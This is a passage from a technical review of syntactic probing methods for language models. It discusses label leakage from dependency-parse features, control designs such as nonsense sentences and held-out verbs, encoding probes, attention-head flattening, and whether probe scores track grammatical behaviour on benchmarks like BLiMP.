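A surface feature uses only the words and their order. Examples are a word's position, its last three letters, the word before it, and the length of the sentence. In the graph of sources, such a feature traces back to the sentence without passing through a parse. Part-of-speech tags don't qualify, even though they are not part of the tree's links, because they already contain grammatical analysis. For example, a word tagged as a determiner nearly always has the dependency label *det*.

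A surface feature can often stand in for a parse feature. Instead of asking whether a noun has a *case* dependent, a script could check whether any of the three preceding words is on a fixed list of prepositions. The constructed sentences below show where the two differ:

| Sentence | Noun | Preposition nearby | Has *case* | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He sat on the chair. | chair | yes | yes | *obl* |
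| She turned on the lights. | lights | yes | no | *obj* |
| He sat on the old wooden kitchen chair. | chair | no | yes | *obl* |

The surface feature is wrong for "lights" because "on" belongs to the verb there, and it misses the last "chair" because too many words come in between. A language model could resolve both cases, so the conditional gain can measure something about the model.

Surface features may still predict the target well, so a probe's score needs to be compared with a baseline that uses them. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* reports on two baselines that ignore which words a sentence contains. One links every word to its neighbour. The other builds one tree for each sentence length, using the links that were most common at that length in the training data. On ordinary sentences, the correlation between predicted and true distances was only 0.078 higher for a structural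 probe on BERT than for the second baseline.

### Features from the words so far

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama read from left to right, so the hidden state for a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. Because a parser normally reads the whole sentence, its output for an early word can contain information about later words that the model has not yet processed.

Take two constructed sentences:

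| Sentence | Model's input up to "answer" | Depth of "answer" | Path label |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knew the answer. | He knew the answer | 1 | obj |
| He knew the answer mattered. | He knew the answer | 2 | ccomp+nsubj |

In the second sentence, "answer" is the subject of "mattered", which heads a clause that is the object of "knew" (*ccomp*). The model's input up to "answer" is the same in both sentences, so its hidden state for "answer" is too. If the two endings are equally common, no probe on that hidden state can choose correctly between *obj* and *nsubj* more than 50% of the time. A probe that also receives the word's depth can be right every time, because a depth of 2 means that another verb is coming. Someone comparing the two scores might conclude that the model hasn't learned some piece of grammar, although the gap arises because its input doesn't yet include the next word.

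One remedy is to run the parser on only the words up to and including the one being labelled. The fragment "He knew the answer" gives *obj* in both cases. This takes a separate parse for every word, and parsers trained on complete sentences may do badly on fragments. In "He knew the", for example, the noun that "the" should depend on is missing. Another remedy is to use the model's hidden state at the end of the sentence, but then the probe also tests whether the model has carried the information forward. Neither remedy is needed for bidirectional models such as BERT.

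Restricting the parser to earlier words doesn't remove label leakage. The parser will usually label "He" as *nsubj* whether it sees a fragment or the full sentence. So if the target is the relation label, the path label from the fragment still contains the answer for most words.

### Test sentences with equal distances

A researcher can also keep the parse but choose sentences in which it doesn't predict the label. A feature with the same value in every condition can't help a probe tell the conditions apart.

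*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* applies this idea to tree distance. Its main stimuli are 1,000 sets of three questions. Each question contains a smaller clause, such as "him eat", whose subject and verb are one link apart in UD in every condition. The researchers trained structural probes on the English Web Treebank for 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then applied them to the questions without further training.

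| Clause | Example | UD distance | Words apart | Probe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 1 | 1 | Baseline |
| Infinitive | What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | 2 | Longer in all 13 models |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 1 | 1 | Shorter in all 13 models |

Both differences from the baseline held at most layers in each model. They were modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with baseline distances of 2 to 3. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the median change was +0.28 for the infinitive and −0.14 for the finite clause.

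Since the UD distance is constant, the probes can't have produced this pattern just by recovering the distances they learned to predict. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance for the infinitive, but not the shorter one for the finite clause. The paper suggests one possible explanation from Minimalist syntax, a theory in which sentences are built in stages called phases. Words in the same completed phase might be closer together in the model's representation.

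Questions with equal distances still differ in other ways. The main verb changes from "see" to "expect" to "think", so the researchers also used "expect" for both the infinitive and the finite clause. The infinitive still had the longer distance in all 13 models, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39. But in four models, the finite clause with "expect" had a slightly longer distance than the bare baseline instead of a shorter one. So the infinitive has the longer distance even when the verb is the same, while the finite clause's shortening relative to the baseline depends partly on the verb.

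The finite clause also has a tensed verb and a matching subject form, "he". To test whether these surface cues explained the result, the researchers left the words unchanged and replaced the model's hidden state for the main verb with one from another condition. In 10 of the 13 models, the distance between the inner subject and verb changed as predicted in both directions of replacement. Surface cues remain a plausible explanation for the other three.

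The researchers also checked their premise by running spaCy's transformer parser on all 3,000 questions. The distance between the inner subject and verb was the same across conditions in 98.8% of the sets, but the distance between "what" and the inner subject, another pair they studied, was the same in only 79.4%. The remaining sets differed by one link. The researchers kept them because the parser gave shorter distances for the infinitives, which worked against the effect they predicted. Removing those sets would have been simpler, and the researchers had already dropped the verbs "convince" and "require" after the parser gave a different structure for them in 37 sets.

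This design prevents leakage only through the features it holds constant. In UD, "to" is a *mark* dependent of "eat", so a feature that records *mark* dependents would identify the infinitive every time. An experiment with several proposed features has to match the sentences on all of them.

### Nonsense sentences

An ordinary syntactic probe may use what words mean instead of how the sentence is put together. For example, the meanings of "dog", "chased" and "cat" already suggest which words go together. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tests for this by replacing words while keeping the dependency tree the same.

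In the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, the researchers replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with an invented word if they had one with the right grammatical form. For example, "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much". The gold links stayed the same. The researchers had trained the probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

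One of their two probes chooses the tree that best fits its predicted distances, and its score is the percentage of gold links it finds. On the nonsense sentences, this score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of context-free word vectors with position information, which means that much of its advantage didn't depend on familiar words.

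Their other probe, a structural probe, gave less favourable results. The table shows each model's lead over the baseline that builds one tree per sentence length:

| Model | Lead on ordinary text | Lead on nonsense | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the nonsense sentences, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour. Both baselines score the same on the two test sets because they ignore the words and the trees haven't changed. GPT-2's drop in score must therefore come from replacing the words.

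It is less clear whether the models or the probes are responsible. A model may represent the grammar of an invented word correctly, but in a form the probe never saw in training. Training the probes on nonsense as well would help settle this, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words. The test also leaves many grammatical clues in place. For example, "your" still signals that a noun is coming, and "-ed" still suggests a verb. The test therefore rules out familiar word meanings as the full explanation of BERT's lead, but does not rule out these clues.

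A probe given path labels from the original trees would show no drop in performance on nonsense sentences, so that test is informative only if the input contains no parse features.

### Held-out verbs

Nonsense words remove many associations at once. A researcher concerned that a probe has memorised answers for particular words can instead keep those words out of the training data.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, made features and labels independent for a construction called control. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, whereas in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. The probe has to identify which of the two should leave. The correct answer follows from the main verb, so a probe could succeed by memorising that "promised" goes with the subject.

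The 48 test sentences cover English, Chinese and German and contain 32 different main verbs. In the standard test, the researchers held out one sentence at a time, which left other sentences with the same verb in the training data. In the stricter test, they held out every sentence with a given verb. These are the results for sentences of the "promised" type, where the answer is the subject:

| Model | One sentence held out | Whole verb held out |
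|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 0.986 | 0.972 |

A score of 0.5 is chance. The two small models appear to encode the relation as well as most readers would expect, until the probe is tested on new verbs. All six models then lost more than 0.4, except on sentences of the "told" type. No model lost more than about 0.11 on those, possibly because the nearest noun is the right answer there.

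Memorised verbs therefore can't explain Qwen3-14B's score. The model may still represent verbs with similar meanings in similar ways, which would let the probe treat a new verb like one it was trained on. The study also has only 24 sentences of this type and one model of this size, so it can't establish that size made the difference.

All eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb, *versprach*. When the researchers held it out, only German sentences of the "told" type remained in training. A probe that associated German with the "told" type would get all eight wrong, which probably accounts for part of the drop to 0.250. The score therefore doesn't mean that Llama encodes the relation backwards.

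### Why a better split doesn't remove the leak

Holding out verbs works because a probe can't infer the answer from the word "promised" alone if it has never seen that word, so it must rely on something else. A path label contains the answer, so no train-test split can remove the leak, even one that keeps tree shapes seen in training out of the test data.

Researchers have studied this kind of overlap in parser evaluation. Søgaard argued in 2020 that some languages seem easier to parse because many of their test trees have the same shape as a training tree. *Revisiting the Effects of Leakage on Dependency Parsing* repeated the analysis with more languages and a newer parser, and found that overlap in unlabelled trees correlated negatively with scores (rank correlations of −0.19 and −0.36 for the two sets of parser results).

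The paper then measures overlap in smaller pieces, each consisting of a word with its head and its dependents. With labels included, this overlap correlated with scores (0.54 and 0.65), but it did not predict the differences between treebanks in a regression. Overlap predicted scores meaningfully only when the parser was tested on 35 languages missing from its training data, and even then it accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation.

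One reason is that parsers can build structures that were absent from their training data. The researchers removed all adjectives that modified subjects from a German training set. The parser still produced 1,698 such modifiers on test data that contained 3,166, presumably because the training set still had adjectives modifying other nouns.

Another reason is that overlapping trees tend to be easy. Across the treebanks, sentences with overlapping trees averaged 8.4 words, compared with 21.6 for the rest, and a short sentence has far fewer possible trees. If a researcher removes every overlapping tree from a probe's test set, the score may fall just because the remaining sentences are longer. Comparing sentences of equal length would separate the effect of overlap from that of length.

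None of this affects a probe that receives path labels. Even if a researcher trained it on sentences of up to ten words and tested it on sentences of more than twenty, so that no tree appeared in both sets, the last part of every test path label would still be the correct relation.

A split by topic has the same limitation. When Waldis and colleagues tested probes for eight models on new topics, the F1 score for dependencies, averaged over the relation labels, fell by a mean of only 1.2 points. The score for classifying arguments as for or against their topic fell by 11.0 points. Only 22% of the word pairs in the new topics were new to the probe, compared with 15% in an ordinary split. A probe that was also given path labels from the same spaCy parses would probably have shown a small drop too, so a small drop can't show whether a probe relies on the model or on a leaked label.

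## Tests whose outcome is not read off the parse

Researchers can use parse features, even path labels, without leakage if the outcome they measure is something the language model computes, such as its hidden states or its preference between two sentences.

A leaky probe would score almost the same if a random number generator replaced the model, but all four outcomes in the table would change. One of them, a probe's errors, still depends partly on the parse.

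| Experiment | Use of the parse | Outcome | What determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding probe | Features for predicting hidden states | Accuracy of the prediction | The model |
| Head flattening | Choice of attention heads | Change in the model's task accuracy | The model |
| Prediction of probe errors | Length and depth of links | Whether a probe finds each link | The model, the probe and the parse |
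| Comparison with behaviour | Scoring a syntactic probe | Preference for grammatical sentences | The model |

### Predicting hidden states from parse features

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use an encoding probe, which reverses an ordinary probe by predicting the model's hidden state for a word from features of that word. Because the target is the hidden state, a feature from the parse can't contain the answer.

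For text, they compared two sets of features. The syntax set came from spaCy and contained each word's part of speech, relation label, depth and position, plus the tree's depth and the number of words. The lexical set was a fastText vector, a list of 100 numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs. They fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts, and kept a fifth of the data for testing.

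They scored the probe by its unexplained variance:

UV = SS<sub>res</sub> / SS<sub>tot</sub> = 1 − *R*²

SS<sub>res</sub> is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual hidden states, and SS<sub>tot</sub> is the sum of the squared differences between the actual hidden states and their mean. A UV of 0 means the regression predicts perfectly, and a UV of 1 means it does no better than always predicting the mean. To measure what a set of features contributes, the researchers removed the set, refitted the regression and recorded how much UV rose.

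In BERT, removing either set raised UV at every layer, and removing the word vectors raised it more. Both effects were larger than in the speech models Shen and colleagues tested. They conclude that correlations between words and grammar can't fully explain why ordinary probes recover syntax. If someone replaced BERT's hidden states with random noise, UV would stay near 1 on held-out data whatever features the regression received, including path labels.

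The BERT result is weaker evidence about grammar than it appears, because the syntax set includes each word's position and the length of the utterance, neither of which requires a parse. BERT adds a position vector to every token before its first layer, so position should help predict its hidden states even if BERT represented no grammar. Putting position and length in a separate set would fix this.

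The word vectors are also an imperfect control for word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them correctly only 62.8% of the time, although most English words are nearly always used as the same part of speech. The syntax features may therefore help partly by supplying information about the word that the regression couldn't get from the fastText vectors. The relation label *det*, for instance, narrows the word down to "the", "a" and a few others.

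Removing features leaves the regression with fewer inputs, which alone could raise UV. As a control, the researchers shuffled a set of features among the samples, which keeps the number of inputs but breaks their connection to the hidden states. Shuffling and removal gave nearly identical curves. They published this comparison only for speaker identity in two speech models, with one random seed, so it gives some support to the method but doesn't directly test the syntax result in BERT.

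Another control gives a reason for caution about ranking words above syntax. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors in a speech model from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors kept about 57% of their contribution on average. With 10 numbers, they kept about 29%. A set of features can therefore appear more important because it has more columns. The researchers put more weight on comparisons of the same features across models.

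Their speech experiments also show that information can be easy to decode but account for little of the variation in a hidden state. They trained one model to identify speakers, and its top layers varied almost entirely with the speaker. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers with better than chance accuracy, but removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe barely changed UV there.

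### How correlated features hide each other's contribution

Removing one set of features measures only what the remaining features can't replace. The scores below are constructed:

| Features in the regression | *R*² | UV |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and words | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Words | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Syntax | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Removing syntax raises UV by 0.05 and removing words raises it by 0.15, a sum of 0.20, but the two sets together explain 0.40 of the variance. Either set can explain the other 0.20 on its own, so removing one set at a time doesn't measure it. The 0.05 alone therefore greatly understates how closely the hidden states follow the syntax features. Removing both sets at once, as Shen and colleagues also did, measures everything the two sets explain.

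*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses features extracted from GPT-2 XL to predict human brain activity. The full regression had an *R*² of 0.092, but the separate contributions of the feature categories added up to 0.066, so 28% of the explained variance belonged to no single category. Lexical features had a separate contribution of 0.000, even though they were the second-largest category in the early layers.

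If a regression includes both the relation label and the path label from a dependency parse, removing the relation label would change nothing, because the last part of the path label still contains it. In a linear regression, the column for *case* is the sum of the columns for all paths that end in *case*. The dependence that gives a leaky probe a near-perfect score would therefore make the relation label look irrelevant in an encoding probe. A researcher can avoid this by removing, at the same time, all features that contain the relation label.

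If the features fully determine the label, conditional probing shows no gain, but an encoding probe can still measure how much the features and label together explain about the hidden states.

### Path labels and attention heads

Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, used path labels to select attention heads. Their paths have two or three links and can start at any word, not just the root. One example is obl+case in "He sat on the chair". They collected the paths from gold trees in the English Web Treebank and kept those that occurred at least 50 times.

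They scored each attention head in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and BERT-large as follows:

1. For each word, find the word that receives the most attention from it.
2. Check whether the two words are the ends of a given path, in either direction.
3. Divide the number of matches by the number of times the path occurs in the treebank.

A path's score is that of its best head. The researchers scored single links, such as *obl*, in the same way. In the three left-to-right models, the most common paths had higher scores than the corresponding links. But a preposition often comes right after the word at the other end of its path, as "of" does in "roof of the barn". A head that always attends to the previous word would get such cases right without any grammar, so the researchers also calculated the scores without adjacent words. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

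| Path or link | All pairs | Without adjacent words |
|---|---|---|
| obl+case | 0.711 | 0.566 |
| *obl* | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| conj+cc | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| *conj* | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| nmod+case | 0.764 | 0.373 |
| *nmod* | 0.423 | 0.426 |

*Conj* links the items in a list, and *cc* marks a word such as "and". The score for nmod+case changes the most, falling by half. Only 1,022 of its 6,883 pairs remain, so 85% were adjacent.

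With all word pairs included, the path scored higher than the corresponding link in all nine comparisons (three paths in three left-to-right models). With adjacent words excluded, it did so in only four, three of which were obl+case scoring higher than *obl*. Sashida and colleagues' statement that the main patterns persist without adjacent words is therefore true of obl+case but not in general. They published this check only for the three most common paths. GPT-2 XL's highest score was 0.947, for the path from "going" to "to" in phrases like "going to get", where the words are often adjacent.

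GPT-2 XL's left-to-right order suggests a simpler explanation for obl+case. When the model processes "on", it hasn't yet received "chair", so "on" can attend to "sat" but not to its own syntactic head. An attention head could link "on" to "sat" by attending to a recent verb, without combining *obl* and *case*. Sashida and colleagues similarly suggest that predicting the next word favours short links to nearby markers. BERT-large reads in both directions, and its best attention head for *case* scored 0.893, compared with 0.688 for obl+case.

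Whether a connection counts as a path also depends on the annotation scheme. spaCy's English parser uses a scheme in which "on" depends directly on "sat", so the same attention head would match a single link.

### Flattening the chosen heads

To test whether the model needs the heads that match a path, Sashida and colleagues replaced those heads' attention weights with nearly uniform ones and measured the model's performance on two tasks.

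Left-to-right models often put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Changing that weight could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to syntax, so the researchers left it alone and spread the rest evenly. If the first token is at position 0 and has weight α, then for the word at position *i*, each position from 1 to *i* receives:

(1 − α) / *i*

In a constructed case with α = 0.6 and *i* = 4, each of the four positions would receive 0.1, so the head could no longer weight "sat" more heavily than "He".

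One task was BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in a single point of grammar. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The other was LAMBADA, in which a model has to predict a word from a longer passage. The drops in GPT-2 XL's accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Flattened heads | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for *obl* | 1.35 | 4.70 |
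| Top 10% for obl+case | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these drops were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads. Flattening both sets causes a larger drop partly because it affects more heads. Most other paths and models showed a similar pattern, but flattening heads chosen for *parataxis*, a relation between loosely joined clauses, had about the same effect as flattening random ones. The difference between flattening chosen and random heads was also smaller for Llama 3 8B on LAMBADA.

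This experiment uses path labels heavily but has no input leakage. The treebank only determines which heads the researchers flatten. The attention weights and the probabilities that decide accuracy on BLiMP come from the model, and the correct answers for BLiMP and LAMBADA don't come from the treebank. If the path labels were meaningless, flattening the chosen heads should do about as much damage as flattening randomly selected ones.

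The same labels would reveal the target relation if they were in a relation probe's input. Flattening every attention head in the model would hardly change the probe's score, because the path label would still come from the treebank.

### What interventions leave open

The results show that GPT-2 XL depends more on the heads that match obl+case than on random heads, but not why. Nearly half of the obl+case pairs in the treebank are adjacent, and the ranking that selected the heads appears to have included those pairs. Many of the chosen heads may therefore attend to the previous word whatever its grammatical role. Flattening such heads could damage a model's handling of word order in general, which would fit the large drop on LAMBADA, a task that isn't specifically about grammar.

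A comparison with random heads can't rule this out, since most of them probably attend to the previous word less often. A better control would be heads that attend to the previous word just as often but match the path less well when the words are further apart. The researcher could also test whether flattening does more harm in sentences where a preposition is several words from its verb than in similar sentences without that structure.

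Intervening on attention heads also shows little about what information passes through them, because attention weights determine only how much a word draws from each of the others. Sashida and colleagues cite earlier findings that changing the weights doesn't always change a model's output much. They also concede that it is unclear why a model would learn paths as well as single links.

A small drop would be hard to interpret too. Other heads may do the same job, so a model can perform well without a head it normally uses. Flattening also produces attention patterns that the model may never have had in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar pattern. Comparison with random heads only partly controls for this, because flattening changes a head more when it concentrates on one word than when its attention is already spread out.

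### Predicting a probe's errors

Diego-Simón and colleagues measured an outcome that depends on both the model and the parse. They trained structural probes on hidden states from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and built a tree from the distances that each probe predicted. They then scored every gold link *e*:

accuracy(*e*) = 1 if the probe's tree contains *e*, and 0 otherwise

Next, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict this score from the link's length in words, the depth of its head and the surprisal of each of its two words. A word's surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the language model assigns to the word given the preceding text. Length and depth were the best predictors. Surprisal had a weaker and less consistent effect.

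Depth and the error score both depend on the same gold tree, but depth doesn't determine the score, since a perfect probe would find every link at every depth. No rule can recover a probe's errors from the tree alone, so this is not the full leakage that occurs with path labels. Depth and the score are not entirely independent, though, because an annotation error can affect both.

Depth may also be a proxy for other properties. The deepest words tend to be in long sentences, which give a probe more words to choose from. A probe's errors also affect one another. A tree of *n* words always has *n* − 1 links, so every false link takes the place of a correct one. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes often link both nouns to the verb, so they miss the preposition's *case* link.

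Surprisal comes from the language model, so it doesn't share a source with the gold links. The shared tree could exaggerate the effect of depth but not that of surprisal, which makes comparing the two slightly unfair. A random forest's importance scores have the same problem as an encoding probe. If length and depth are correlated, the forest may attribute some of one feature's importance to the other.

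The researchers generated sentences that separate depth in the tree from length, the distance between a subject and its verb. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", every subject is next to its verb, but the later clauses are deeper in the tree. Accuracy fell with depth, then recovered somewhat in the last clause. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb are adjacent, but "mouse" and "moves" are nine words apart. Accuracy in these sentences was higher for the deeper pairs. Depth therefore makes links harder for the probe when length is constant, but length has a larger effect.

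These results still don't show whether the effect of length comes from the model or the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join adjacent words, so training may have biased the probe toward short links. The model may also represent long links in a form that a linear probe can't read, or fail to represent them accurately. A researcher could test the first explanation by training the probe on a balanced mix of short and long links and checking whether the effect of length shrinks.

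### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour

Even without leakage, a good probe score may have little to do with how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on Stanza's parses of the Penn Treebank, then applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. For each model, they compared the share of links the probe found with the model's accuracy on BLiMP's sentence pairs.

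A correlation between the two wouldn't necessarily involve syntax, because a model with better hidden states overall might do well on both. The researchers therefore added a control probe, which uses the hidden states of two words to predict how similar the words are. The correct answer is the distance between the words' GloVe vectors, which are the same in every sentence. The two words in each pair have the same part of speech, so the probe can't succeed just by distinguishing nouns from verbs. In a test with 500 words in ten contexts each, the control probe removed nearly all the variation due to context.

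They then fitted two regressions across the 32 models:

*y* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + ε

*y* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + ε

Here *y* is accuracy on BLiMP, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the syntactic probe's score, *x*<sub>2</sub> is the control probe's score and ε is the error. If β<sub>1</sub> shrinks when *x*<sub>2</sub> enters the regression, some of the apparent effect of syntax comes from the general quality of the hidden states. These are the results without the control:

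| Probe | Predicts | β<sub>1</sub> | *p* | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Tree distances | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | Tree distances | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | Each word's head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

When the structural probe finds 10 percentage points more links, the BLiMP score is only about 1.3 points higher on average, and this slope (β<sub>1</sub> = 0.133) is not statistically significant. Adding the control lowered it to 0.109.

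Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't predict grammatical performance at all, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The published figures for the structural probe imply a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The models are also not independent, since they include four sizes of GPT-2 and five versions of Llama. The data do rule out the strong relationship that someone would need to use this probe's score in place of a grammar test.

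Only one of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, anaphor agreement (the choice between words such as "himself" and "herself"), had a significant relationship with any of the syntactic probes after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suspect that this result is spurious, because the control probe also predicted performance in one area, irregular word forms, where it had no obvious reason to. Their caution about isolated correlations is fair, but the control probe didn't predict anaphor agreement. Including the control probe also left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168 instead of 0.165, so general quality doesn't explain this result.

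The researchers also tested whether the probe's success was connected to the model's success within each model. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb has to agree with "prints", not "vase", so a probe that links "prints" to "aggravate" has found the link that matters for choosing between "aggravate" and "aggravates". In three of four difficult sets of sentence pairs, however, the probe's success matched the model's only 40–60% of the time for most models.

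This match rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the model and the probe each succeed. If a model chose correctly in every pair and the probe found the link half the time, they would match in 50% of cases, and the probe's errors would not help predict the model's. Another comparison avoids this by testing whether the probe found more of the tree in sentences where the model chose correctly. It found significantly more for at least five models in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets.

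Even without leakage, a high probe score therefore doesn't show that a model will choose grammatical sentences more often than a model with a lower score. A relation probe with path labels in its input would be even less useful for this comparison, because all 32 models would score near 100% and their scores would barely differ.

The weak correlations don't prove that models ignore the structure that probes find. All 32 models may represent enough of that structure for BLiMP and differ in accuracy for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this by altering the hidden states, but they cite *What if this modified that?* (2021), in which Tucker, Qian and Levy did so using information that a probe had identified. These changes sometimes affected the models' behaviour as expected, but not consistently across models or probes.

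Behaviour isn't a complete measure of what a model represents either. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to recognise grammatical sentences directly, without predicting a tree. Probes that judged each sentence on its own were generally less accurate than a comparison of the model's probabilities for the two sentences in a pair. But comparing a probe's outputs for the two sentences was more accurate than comparing the probabilities on some BLiMP datasets, in nearly all the models. For the constructions in those datasets, the hidden states distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more reliably than the model's probabilities do.

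A probe's target can come from the language model, as its input does. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), one probe uses the hidden state at a given word to predict the length-adjusted log probability of the text up to that point. Neither the input nor the target comes from a parse, so the parse can't leak labels into the features.
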